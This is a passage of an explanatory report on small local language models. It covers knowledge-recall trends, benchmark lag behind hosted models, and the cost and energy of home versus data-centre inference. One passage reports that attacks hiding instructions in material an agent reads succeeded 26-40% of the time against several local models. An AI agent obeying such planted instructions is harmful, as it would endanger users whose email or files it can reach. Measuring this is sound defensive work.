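| DeepSeek R1 (Qwen 32B) | DeepSeek R1's written reasoning | 62.0 | 74.0 |
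| QwQ-32B | reinforcement learning | 59.0 | 76.0 |

QwQ-32B gained about as much from reinforcement learning as the distilled models did from imitating larger ones. All three models gained 12 to 15 points on GPQA Diamond from the further training, but the two with MMLU-Pro scores gained only 4 to 6 points on that benchmark. This agrees with a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, in which models were already close to the best attainable score on MMLU-Pro before post-training but far below it on maths and instruction-following. Post-training seems mainly to teach a model to make better use of what it has already learned.

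### Longer answers

Reasoning models score higher partly because they write more. The 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that Lotfi and colleagues tested at 16 bits wrote an average of 5,200 tokens per competition problem. A 9-billion-parameter model writing that much does about as much arithmetic as a 156-billion-parameter model writing a 300-token answer. On a laptop with Apple's M5 chip, a 4-bit version of the 9B model would need at least three minutes to write 5,200 tokens, compared with about ten seconds for 300.

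Xiao and colleagues left reasoning models out of their estimates and suggest that density should eventually be measured against the computation spent on each answer instead of the number of parameters. The number of parameters is still the right measure for working out what will fit on a graphics card, but the scores in the table of 7- to 9-billion-parameter models overstate how much better the newer ones are at the same speed.

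### Recall of obscure facts has hardly improved

The strongest evidence against the Densing Law comes from a test of memory. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 201 models 1,400 factual questions, such as the year a particular bridge opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, chose facts that a model can't work out from a rule or from other things it knows.

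The questions fall into seven tiers of 200, based on which of six models can answer them. The models increase in size from Qwen2.5 0.5B to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to a model's tier if that model answers it and the next smaller one doesn't. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six could answer. A model's overall score is its average score across the tiers.

For 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rises steadily with the logarithm of the size. The fitted line is roughly

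score = 24 + 15.9 × log10(parameters in billions)

It predicts a score of 39% for a model with 8 billion parameters, 47% for one with 27 billion and 72% for one with a trillion. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicts the score better than the number used per token. Such a model can therefore run as fast as a small one while storing about as much knowledge as its total parameter count suggests.

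Li then added the release date to the formula, for 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026:

score = β₀ + β₁ × log10(parameters) + β₂ × months

If effective size doubles every 3.5 months, as in the Densing Law, log10 of effective parameters rises by 0.301 in that time. With β₁ at 0.149, a model of fixed size should then gain 0.149 × 0.301 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.0129 (1.3 percentage points) a month, which is 42 points over the whole period. The measured gain was 0.0013 a month, or about 4 points over the period. The 95% confidence interval for the monthly gain runs from −0.0004 to 0.0033, so the true gain could well be zero.

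Recall per parameter may still be improving. At 0.0013 a month, effective size for recall would double about every three years, and at the top of the interval, about every 14 months. Both rates are far slower than the Densing Law's.

Li also collected developers' published scores on standard benchmarks and fitted the same formula to them. The resulting fit is the closest thing to a 2026 update of the Densing Law.

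| Test | Open models | Points gained per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's questions | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

Models of a given size have improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. Scores on SimpleQA, the only other purely factual test in the comparison, are consistent with Li's result, though they were available for only ten models.

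Li produced the first version of this study in about four days, mostly with AI agents, and nobody reviewed it before it appeared. Sturb and LawrenceC reran it and found that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. They also found that the code scored small models more generously than the text described. After they corrected both problems, the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion, so the method is a poor guide to the size of closed models.

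The trend in recall stayed flat in all their checks, with the monthly gain always within 0.004 of zero. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, left out the reasoning versions, left out the models that had defined the tiers, and tried both ways of scoring. Li then removed 89 flawed questions, dropped the penalty for wrong answers and got the result described above. Sturb and LawrenceC add that it contradicts the Densing Law only for recall of rare facts, which the law was never meant to cover.

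Refusals could hide some progress, because Li counts "I don't know" as a miss and some newer models decline to answer more often. Claude Sonnet 4, a hosted model, refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, while its predecessor refused 15%. Li excluded the open models that refused most when fitting the line relating score to size, but a smaller rise in refusals among the rest would still make recall appear to have improved less than it has.

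### Why facts take up room

In theory, better training should increase a model's skills more than the number of facts it can store. A model can learn one method for solving equations and apply it to many problems, so a better training recipe can add skill without adding parameters. Facts such as the year a bridge opened have to be stored separately. If 500 years are equally likely given everything else the model has learned, storing the right one takes log2(500), or about 9 bits, and no better training method can reduce that.

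In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) trained models on controlled sets of facts and found that the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Li cites a later estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits. At these rates, an 8-billion-parameter model could hold 2 to 3.6 GB of facts if it stored nothing else. Li also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters.

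A ternary weight can hold at most 1.58 bits of information, so rounding a model that already stores as many facts as it can must destroy some of them. This may be why Malik and colleagues' ternary Qwen3 4B lost far more on knowledge questions than on questions about a passage in front of it.

Still, the flat trend doesn't show that current models can't store more facts. One commenter on Sturb and LawrenceC's post suggests that training on very obscure facts isn't worth the money to developers. In that case, recall at a given size could still rise if developers chose to train on those facts. Li's data can't distinguish this explanation from a storage limit, because either would produce a flat trend.

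### Can a search tool supply the facts?

The usual reply is that a small model doesn't need to remember facts it can look up. Mallen and colleagues (2023), whom Li cites, found that looking up text works for obscure facts where a model's own memory fails. This helps only if the model searches when it doesn't know the answer and reads the results correctly.

Small models are fairly good at reading, and even the ternary Qwen3 4B answered most questions about a passage correctly. Some of them are worse at recognising when they can't answer a question. When Google's smaller Gemma models couldn't answer one of Li's harder questions, they gave a confident wrong answer 89 to 97% of the time instead of declining to answer. Questions about founding years are especially risky because any plausible year looks like an answer. A model like this would often fail to search if left to decide when to do so.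 A program can avoid this by searching for every question, but the model then has to read several pages of results each time, which is slow and fills the KV cache.

Li's study doesn't test search. Li found no sign that any of the models used it, and left scores obtained with search out of the comparison with standard benchmarks. A direct test would put Li's questions to one small model with and without a search tool. Without that test, the case for search rests on combining separate findings about reading, recall and overconfidence. The case is strongest for questions that a single document can answer, and weaker when the model needs a fact in the middle of a long chain of reasoning and doesn't detect that it is missing.

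Lookup tables like Qwen 4's, which can sit on an SSD, can keep more facts on the machine without searching. Li's line relates recall to total parameters, so if the table stores facts as well as ordinary weights do, the model should know more than others that need the same amount of fast memory. Li's data end in June 2026, six months before Qwen 4 came out, so they can't show whether the table stores facts that well.

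## How do models that fit on a personal computer compare with hosted ones today?

By most estimates, the best models that fit on a gaming card do about as well as the best hosted models did six months to a year earlier. They are now only a few points behind current hosted models on short questions, but the gap is larger and harder to measure on long tasks.

### The strongest models for each machine

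Artificial Analysis ranks open models with 4 to 40 billion parameters by its Progress Index. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. The table below combines scores for November 2026, from *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, with scores for December, from the Chinese edition of the same page, *小型开放权重 AI 模型比较(4B-40B)*. All the scores are from December except that of Qwen3.8 27B, which ranked fourth that month. Memory figures marked "about" assume 4.5 bits per weight.

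| Model | Parameters (used per token) | 4-bit weights | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4 35B-A3B | 35 billion (3 billion) | 20.5–24.7 GB | 300 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion (5.4 billion) | about 15 GB | 300 |
| Nanbeige4.3 33B | 33 billion | about 19 GB | 299 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 17 GB | 303 (November) |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 18 GB | 268 |
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 15 billion (2.8 billion) | about 8 GB | 264 |
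| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 36 billion (3 billion) | 22 GB | 260 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 7 billion | about 4 GB | 256 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 19.2 GB | 253 |

Differences of a few points mean little here, since Nanbeige's score fell from 306 to 299 between the two lists. Speed is a better basis for choosing among the top four. Qwen 4 reached 127 tokens per second on an RTX 3090 in Bartlett's test. Qwen3.8 27B, a dense model, ran at 15 to 30 tokens per second on a high-end MacBook Pro, according to IntuitionLabs.

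K2 Horizon 7B, from the Institute of Foundation Models, fits on almost any recent laptop. It scores slightly higher than Gemma 4 31B, which Google released in April and which has more than four times as many parameters.

These scores also depend on letting the models reason at length. In the November list, Qwen3.8 27B fell from 303 to 262 with its reasoning switched off, which put it below Muse Glimmer. Small models tend to reason at especially great length. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), each of the four Qwen3.5 models with under 10 billion parameters wrote more than 230 million tokens to complete the full set, far more than the leading hosted models. A laptop generating 30 tokens per second would need almost three months to write that much.

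Models small enough for phones are still far behind hosted ones. Gemma 4 E2B, Google's 0.8 GB phone model, has a published score of 43.4% on GPQA Diamond, about half the best models' score. In September, OpenBMB's 2.6-billion-parameter model scored 15 on Artificial Analysis's main index, while the best hosted models scored 53, possibly on a slightly different version of the index.

### Edge0's claims

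The start-up Edge0 (2026) says it has overcome these limits. Its Edge0-145B, released on 12 November, has 145 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion per token. Edge0 reports that the model runs at more than 80 tokens per second on a laptop, with peak memory use of 29 GB, and says it rivals hosted models at coding and reasoning. It also reports that a 35-billion-parameter model runs at 37 tokens per second on an iPhone 18 Pro Max, using about 2.5 GB of memory.

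The design resembles the offloading described earlier. Experts are in groups of 64, and each group shares two large matrices, which greatly reduces the data to store and read. The most frequently used experts stay in graphics memory, about 40 GB of experts are kept in ordinary memory, and about 48 GB of vocabulary data stays on the SSD. The 29 GB figure can't include all 40 GB of experts, so a laptop with 32 GB may not be enough. If the 145 billion parameters include the vocabulary data, more than half of the model's storage is a lookup table like Qwen 4's.

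All of these figures come from Edge0's own tests, and no outside group seems to have checked them yet. The weights are public, so anyone with the right laptop could check them.

### Scores beside hosted models

The best-documented local model is Qwen3.8 27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5.6 Luna, a hosted OpenAI model (Willison, 2026). Two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters scored one point higher. A month earlier, the best hosted models were Claude Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

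Qwen3.8 27B was far ahead of other models its size. A week earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) had reported scores of 35 for Meta's new 30-billion-parameter model, 30 for Gemma 4 31B and 38 for Qwen3.6 27B. Qwen3.8 27B therefore scored 14 points higher than Alibaba's previous generation without adding parameters.

But a score like 52 probably comes from a model too large for any gaming card. The published 16-bit weights of Qwen3.8 27B take up 55.6 GB. *Qwen3.8 27B GPTQ Int4*, the documentation for a volunteer's 4-bit version, gives its size as 19.5 GB and reports no comparison with the original, because a 32 GB card can't hold both. Earlier sections showed that good 4-bit versions of models this size lose little on short tests but can make many more mistakes when using tools.

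### How many months behind?

Epoch AI measured the gap in months in August 2025. It first worked out how large a model fits on one gaming card:

memory = weights + KV cache + 2 GiB for the software

With 0.54 bytes per parameter and 6.6 GiB for a cache of 8,000 tokens, the largest model that fits has about 27 billion parameters on a 24 GB card and 40 billion on a 32 GB card. Epoch AI then fitted one trend line to the best open models within these limits and another to the best models of any kind, and measured the average distance between the two lines.

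| Measure | Lag of models that fit on one card |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LMArena | 12.4 months |

LMArena shows people two anonymous answers and asks which they prefer. It is the only one of the four measures without an answer key, and it shows by far the longest lag between hosted models and those that fit on a personal computer. That fits Epoch AI's warning that developers tune small open models to benchmarks.

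Graphics cards can now hold larger models than Epoch AI assumed, because newer models need less cache. In Muse Glimmer, three of every four layers attend to only the last 2,048 tokens, and Artificial Analysis estimates that the model's cache takes at least about 1.8 GB for 128,000 tokens. With a cache of that size, Epoch AI's formula gives a limit of about 37 billion parameters for a 24 GB card.

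Epoch AI doesn't seem to have updated the estimate, but its later data allow a rough check. Its Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, scaled so that GPT-5 gets 150. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, the hosted version of Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, from February, scores 144.9. OpenAI's o3 passed that level in April 2025, ten months before the Qwen model. The Qwen score is uncertain (141 to 151), so the true lag could be anything from about three months to over a year. This is only one model, but the comparison doesn't suggest that the lag has shrunk much since 2025.

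Epoch AI's better-known figure of a four-month lag is for the best open-weight models of any size, most of which are far too big for a personal computer. It is an average over January to May 2026 and amounts to 8 ECI points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results for particular skills. In October, the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind in computer security, and in September open-weight models were about 7 months behind in understanding photos of furniture assembly.

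### Why the real lag may be longer

Open models look closer to the frontier on public benchmarks than on private ones. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle and others, uses 17 benchmarks, 8 of them private. It sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 crossed them in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

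In 2026 the gap was roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, so the public benchmarks understate it by nearly half. On both, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

Ihle and colleagues suggest that developers of open models either train on tasks like those in public tests or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Some private test results may exaggerate the gap, however. OpenAI funded one of the private tests, FrontierMath, and has access to most of its problems, which can only help closed models. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes them perform worse. The benchmarks include open models of all sizes, and the effect may be stronger for small ones if Epoch AI is right about how their developers work.

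Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open models take to match the first closed model halves with each era. In the reasoning era, open models took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 in 6. This is a clear improvement, though 6 months is well over half of 8.5. Cloutier and colleagues measure the time taken to match a model whose successors are already out, and they concede that developers can easily raise scores on public tests by training on close imitations of the tasks. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

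Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, explains that leading American laboratories pay very large sums for new training tasks, which other developers buy later at a steep discount. Open models therefore keep up well with closed ones on coding and terminal tasks, which have been popular for some time. Lambert expects open models to struggle in newer areas such as law and accounting, where training data is more private.

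Replacing old tests with new ones can also widen the gap. In July 2026, Kimi K3, the best open-weight model, scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index, three points below Claude Fable 5. A revised version in September included 657 private tasks in business software. On that version the gap doubled to six points, with Kimi K3 at 44 and Claude Fable 5 at 50, according to an Artificial Analysis post archived by The Code. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had been one point ahead of Qwen3.8 27B in August, dropped from 53 to 36. A small model that owed part of its score to the older tests would probably have fallen by a similar amount.

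The October version of the index takes this further. Its largest knowledge-work test consists of simulated business projects that last several weeks and come with thousands of files, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most of the index now uses private data. Inkling 2 Mini, joint first among the small models in December, scores 20 on the index.

Every estimate of this kind starts from a hosted model's release date, but its developer may have had the model for months by then. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and they estimate that Anthropic held back the model behind Claude Fable 5 for about 114 days. Adding 114 days would nearly double Epoch AI's estimate of four months, although developers of open models also take some time to release theirs. This delay matters little to someone choosing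 between a local model and a hosted one, because they can't use an unreleased model either way.

### Where the gap is small and where it is large

Qwen compares Qwen3.8 27B with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released six months earlier.

| Test | Qwen3.8 27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (short programs) | 90.3 | 88.8 |
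| IFBench (following instructions) | 79.5 | 62.5 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 84.3 | 72.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a command line) | 73.0 | 78.2 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (writing a whole software project) | 42.3 | 47.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 30.8 | 40.0 |

These are the developer's own tests, and Anthropic had already released stronger models by August. Small differences are also unreliable. Qwen reports a GPQA Diamond score of 87.8 for its earlier model, Qwen3.6 27B, while the table in Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists 84.2.

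Gaps are smallest on short questions, partly because scores are near the maximum. In Hugging Face's table, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer and Qwen3.6 27B are within 2.2 points of each other on GPQA Diamond, with Gemma highest. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests changes to real software projects, Gemma scores 36.9 and the other two score over 50. The gap is wider on Humanity's Last Exam, which requires more specialised knowledge and leaves more room for improvement.

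**Long documents** are difficult for every model. The GDP.pdf test has 100 tasks based on professional documents totalling 4,592 pages. Each task has about 13 criteria on average, and a model must meet all of them to pass. GPT-6 Astra, the best hosted model, passed 33.2% of the tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Local models can do well on easier tests of this kind, such as Artificial Analysis's long-context reasoning test, where Muse Glimmer scored 80%. Lambert finds that open models in general are less reliable with long contexts and that users have to restart their agents more often.

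Local models have improved fastest on **long coding tasks**. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, Qwen reports a rise from 13.3 for Qwen3.6 27B to 42.2 for Qwen3.8 27B, while the GPQA Diamond score rose by only 1.4 points. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows a rough comparison of local and hosted models on long tasks. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points went with a doubling of the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B was 11.7 points behind the best hosted model in February 2026, which implies that the hosted model could handle tasks about five times as long. The 5-point relationship may no longer be accurate.

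**Office work by agents** gives mixed results. GDPval-AA has AI judges compare the documents that two models produce for the same professional task, and turns the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. Artificial Analysis measured 1141 for Qwen3.6 27B, the same as for Google's small hosted model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 953 for Muse Glimmer, so the judges should prefer Qwen's work to Muse Glimmer's about three times in four. Muse Glimmer did better at using tools to handle bank customers' requests. It completed 24% of tasks, compared with 18% for Flash-Lite and 17% for Qwen, though all three rates would be too low for a real bank.

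Local agents also have weaknesses that a benchmark average can hide. When Muse Glimmer failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 82% of the time, compared with 49% for Qwen3.6 27B and 34% for Flash-Lite. Hugging Face's table also includes a test in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. The attacks succeeded 26% of the time against Gemma 4 31B, 28% against Muse Glimmer and 40% against Qwen3.6 27B. Those rates matter to anyone who gives a local agent access to email or files, however well it scores on coding.

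A model that needs supervision can still be useful. One programmer who commented on Ihle and colleagues' analysis has access to Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6 27B but sometimes chooses Qwen. It automates much of the boring work, and the programmer still understands the code because Qwen can't work unsupervised for long.

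## Is it cheaper and more efficient to run a model at home or in a data centre?

A programmer who gives routine work to a local model pays for electricity and perhaps for a graphics card. Hosting companies charge well under a dollar per million tokens to run many of the same open-weight models. The comparison depends mostly on how much work the hardware does while it is switched on, and data centre hardware does far more because each chip serves many people at once.

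### One read of the weights, many answers

Reading the weights from memory limits how fast a model can answer a single user, but batching lets many users share each read. If 32 people are waiting for answers, the processor can read each weight once, multiply it by the activations of all 32 conversations, and produce one token for each. This takes 1/32 as much reading per token as serving them one at a time.

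Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the effect with Qwen3 8B on one H100, a data-centre card with 80 GB of memory. The costs are based on a rental price of $4 an hour for the card.

| Requests at once | Tokens per second, all users | Latency in seconds | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 1.83 | $7.96 |
| 8 | 947 | 1.92 | $1.17 |
| 32 | 3,377 | 2.13 | $0.33 |
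| 128 | 10,230 | 2.82 | $0.11 |
| Continuous | 17,686 | 6.54 | $0.06 |

In the last row, the server starts a new request as soon as another finishes, so no place in the batch stays empty. With 128 requests, the card generated 73 times as many tokens as with one, and each answer took only about 50% longer.

The gain shrinks as the batch grows. Quadrupling the batch from 32 requests to 128 only tripled the output. Requests in a batch share each read of the weights, but every token needs its own multiplications, so eventually the chip spends longer calculating than reading. By the formula given earlier for Bonsai, this happens at about 300 simultaneous answers on an H100 with 16-bit weights, and about 10 on an RTX 3090 with 4-bit weights.

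Users can't share the KV cache either. The processor reads each conversation's own cache at every step, so

bytes read per token = weights ÷ users + KV cache per user

Verma found that an H100 running Qwen3 14B had room for 245,088 tokens of cache, enough for 119 conversations of 2,048 tokens but only 7 of 32,768. The weights take about 30 GB and the cache about 0.16 MB per token of conversation. Compared with running one conversation at a time, batching 119 short ones reduces the memory read per generated token from 30 GB to 0.6 GB, a factor of about 50. Batching 7 long ones reduces it from 35 GB to 9.6 GB, a factor of less than four. Batching therefore helps much less with agents that have long histories, although newer models with compressed caches lose less of the benefit.

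Software also affects efficiency. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) reports that energy per generated token for Llama 3.1 8B stopped improving much beyond four requests, but that test used a general-purpose library and 32-bit weights. Verma still saw large savings at 64 requests with software built for serving many users.

### What a million tokens costs

Suppose someone buys a $2,500 graphics card to run the 4-bit version of Gemma 4 31B. The card draws 350 W and generates 40 tokens per second, about four fifths of an RTX 3090's limit for a file of that size. Card prices vary a lot, so these inputs are only a plausible example. The electricity comes to

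350 W ÷ 40 tokens per second = 8.75 joules per token, or 2.4 kWh per million tokens

*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) uses an electricity price of $0.12 per kWh, the average for American businesses, and puts the European business average at about $0.27. The electricity for a million tokens costs $0.29 at the American price and $0.66 at the European price. Households usually pay more than businesses.

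The cost of the card depends on utilisation, the share of the time that it is working:

card cost per million tokens = price ÷ (millions of tokens it could generate in its lifetime × utilisation)

A card that runs non-stop for three years generates 3.8 billion tokens, at a cost of $0.66 per million. Few people keep a card that busy. At 2% utilisation, or about half an hour a day, the cost rises to $33 per million.

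OpenRouter's *Google: Gemma 4 31B* lists the model's prices on a marketplace for hosted models. In November 2026, most providers there charged $0.10 to $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.34 to $0.40 per million output tokens. University of Florida's *Gemma 4 31b* lists $0.12 and $0.36. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 and $40 for a leading closed model.

| Cost per million output tokens | Card | Electricity | Total |
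|---|---|---|---|
| Home card, always busy | $0.66 | $0.29 | $0.95 |
| Home card, busy 2% of the time | $33 | $0.29 | $33 |
| Home card bought for another reason | – | $0.29 | $0.29 |
| Hosted Gemma 4 31B | – | – | about $0.36 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | $40 |

Running a model on a home graphics card costs more than twice as much per token as using the hosted version of the same model, even if the card is in constant use. If the card is busy for half an hour a day, each token costs nearly as much as one from one of the most capable hosted models.

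*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) compares the two options over time, for a machine that works eight hours a day, twenty days a month. In simplified form, the calculation is

months to break even = price of the card ÷ (hosted bill per month − electricity per month)

On that schedule the example card generates 23 million tokens a month. Those tokens would cost $8.30 from a hosted service and cost $6.70 in electricity at home, so the card saves $1.60 a month and pays for itself in about 130 years. At European electricity prices it would never pay for itself. Compared with Claude Fable 5.2, it would pay for itself in less than three months, but only if Gemma could do the same work, which it can't for hard tasks.

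Input tokens improve the case for the home card, because it reads prompts much faster than it writes. At 1,000 tokens per second, reading a million tokens uses about a cent of electricity, while a hosting company charges 10 to 15 cents. If the user's agents read ten tokens for every one they write, the card breaks even in about eight years, which is still longer than most people would expect to keep it.

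Knoop and Holtmann reach a much more favourable conclusion. They tested NVIDIA's RTX 5060 Ti, 5070 Ti and 5090 with models of 8 to 27 billion parameters, and found that the hardware pays for itself in under four months at 30 million tokens a day. They put electricity at $0.001 to $0.04 per million tokens and the full cost, including the card, at $0.02 to $0.09. But 30 million tokens a day means 347 per second around the clock, and their cards reached such speeds by serving 4 to 256 requests at once, so the result applies to a small company with a steady stream of work. Recovering the price of a $2,000 RTX 5090 in four months would also require saving at least $0.55 per million tokens, which is more than most hosts now charge for output from Gemma 4 31B.

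One person can do some batching too, for example by running several agents at once. With the 19.2 GB Gemma file loaded, a 24 GB card has room for three or four conversations of 32,000 tokens. Running them together could cut the cost per token to about a third, if the user has that much work to run.

### A computer the user already owns

For someone who already owns the graphics card for gaming, the only added cost is electricity. In the Gemma example, that makes local use slightly cheaper than hosted use at American electricity prices and nearly twice as expensive at European ones. A mixture-of-experts model costs less to run. Qwen 4 35B-A3B ran at 127 tokens per second on an RTX 3090. At 350 W, that uses 0.8 kWh per million tokens, which costs $0.09 in America and $0.21 in Europe.

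The savings are largest when a small model processes far more text than it generates. *Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing* (2026) describes Microsoft's Phi-4-mini running on a laptop with an RTX 2060 chip. For each sensor reading, the model took about 400 input tokens and generated one output token. For 100,000 readings a day, the electricity cost $0.064, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini would have cost $32.10.

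That 500-fold difference comes partly from comparing a small open model with a more expensive closed one. Some hosts have sold Qwen3 8B, which is larger than Phi-4-mini, for $0.035 per million input tokens. At that price the same readings would cost about $1.50 a day. The laptop would still be over twenty times cheaper, but the saving would fall from nearly $12,000 a year to around $500.

### Energy per token

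The electricity bill at home reflects a difference in energy efficiency. Verma also measured how many joules an H100 uses per generated token.

| Model | 1 request | 16 requests | 64 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, 16 bits | 4.70 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 32B, 16 bits | 12.85 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 32B, 4-bit AWQ | 8.16 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

The bottom row is close to the home example, a 4-bit model with 31 billion parameters at 8.75 joules per token. With a single user, the H100 is hardly more efficient than the gaming card. With 64 users, it uses nearly 40 times less energy per token. Almost all of its advantage therefore comes from batching.

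These figures cover only the graphics card. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports that such chips use 50 to 70% of a data centre's power, with the rest going to things like cooling and networking. Allowing for that, the hosted model uses 0.32 to 0.45 joules per token, still about 20 to 27 times less than the home card. The home figure still leaves out the rest of the computer.

Energy per token can mislead when answers differ in length. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) splits the energy of a batch into a fixed part and a part for each generation step:

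energy per token = fixed energy ÷ (requests × tokens per answer) + energy per step ÷ requests

Longer answers spread the fixed energy use over more tokens, so they use less energy per token but more in total. On the example card, a 300-token answer takes about 0.7 Wh and a reasoning model's 5,000-token answer about 12 Wh.

### Intelligence per Watt

Tokens also differ in value, since a better model's answer is more likely to be right. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, therefore measured

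accuracy per watt = share of queries answered well ÷ average power in watts

The group, from Stanford and the hosting company Together AI, collected just over a million English queries, each needing a single answer. Half were real prompts from ChatGPT users and nearly half were reasoning questions in subjects such as maths and physics. The other 38,500 came from two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. For the chat prompts, an AI judge compared each local model's answer with one from Qwen3 235B, and counted a win or a tie as a success. The other queries had reference answers.

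The tests covered more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token, including models from the Qwen3, gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and Granite 4.0 families. The chips ranged from an Apple M4 Max and two NVIDIA workstation cards to data-centre chips such as NVIDIA's B200. A separate test used an iPhone 16 Pro.

The headline result is that local models can answer 88.7% of the queries. A query counts if any one of the 20-odd models answered it well, so to match that result a user would need all of them and a way to know which to ask. Lucky guesses also inflate the figure on the multiple-choice tests. If twenty models guessed independently on a question with ten options, at least one would be right 88% of the time.

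The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, answered 71.3% of the queries, running on a Mac with 128 GB of memory. In a comparison across the four sets of queries, the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which fits on a gaming card, averaged 66.7% and Google's hosted Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 80.3%. Local models did best on chat, where the top one succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 65% on the reasoning questions. These models date from 2025, and newer ones such as Qwen3.8 27B would probably do better.

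Saad-Falcon and colleagues also took the best local model and chip from each of three years.

| Year | Model | Chip | Queries answered well | Accuracy per watt, in thousandths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.79 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 1.80 |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 4.18 |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold, combining a 3.1-fold gain from better answers with a 1.7-fold gain from chips that draw less power. The 2025 machine had five times as much memory as the 2023 card, so some of the improvement in answers came from running a model too large for the older card.

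With identical models answering one query at a time, the B200 delivered 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as Apple's M4 Max. A model gives much the same answers on either chip, so this ratio mainly reflects power draw. Dividing accuracy by accuracy per watt gives about 350 W for the Mac and 250 W for the B200. But Apple gives 145 W as the maximum for a whole Mac Studio with this chip. If that is right, the 350 W figure is far too high, and the Mac would deliver more accuracy per watt than the B200.

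Energy per query is a better guide to efficiency because it also accounts for how long the chip takes. By that measure, the B200 was 1.6 to 2.3 times as efficient as the Mac when running one query at a time. Serving 64 queries together cut the B200's energy per query for Qwen3 8B from 6,449 joules to 548. The Mac used about 28 times as much as that, or about 11 times as much if it drew only 145 W.

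Accuracy per watt and energy per query can favour different machines, as tests on agents show. On 80 command-line tasks, the Mac ran the open model MiniMax-M2.5 at 295 W and took 22.3 seconds per query, while a server with eight H100s drew 1,151 W and took 2.0 seconds. The Mac scored 3.7 times higher on accuracy per watt but used 2.9 times as much energy per query. Accuracy per watt doesn't account for how long a query takes, so a slow chip can score well if it draws little power. The measure is useful for judging whether a model can run within a laptop's power limit, but it is a poor guide to the electricity bill.

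### Laptops, phones and low-bit weights

Many laptops have no powerful graphics chip, so they run models on the main processor. Alvarez, Genuardi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Energy Efficiency of Local LLMs*, ran a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B this way on a MacBook Pro with an M2 chip and on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer. They measured power with a meter on the charging cable. The MacBook drew up to 43 W and took 13 seconds per prompt, using about 0.16 Wh. The Raspberry Pi drew 14 W but took 88 seconds, so it used about twice the energy. The electricity for a thousand prompts on the MacBook would cost about two cents.

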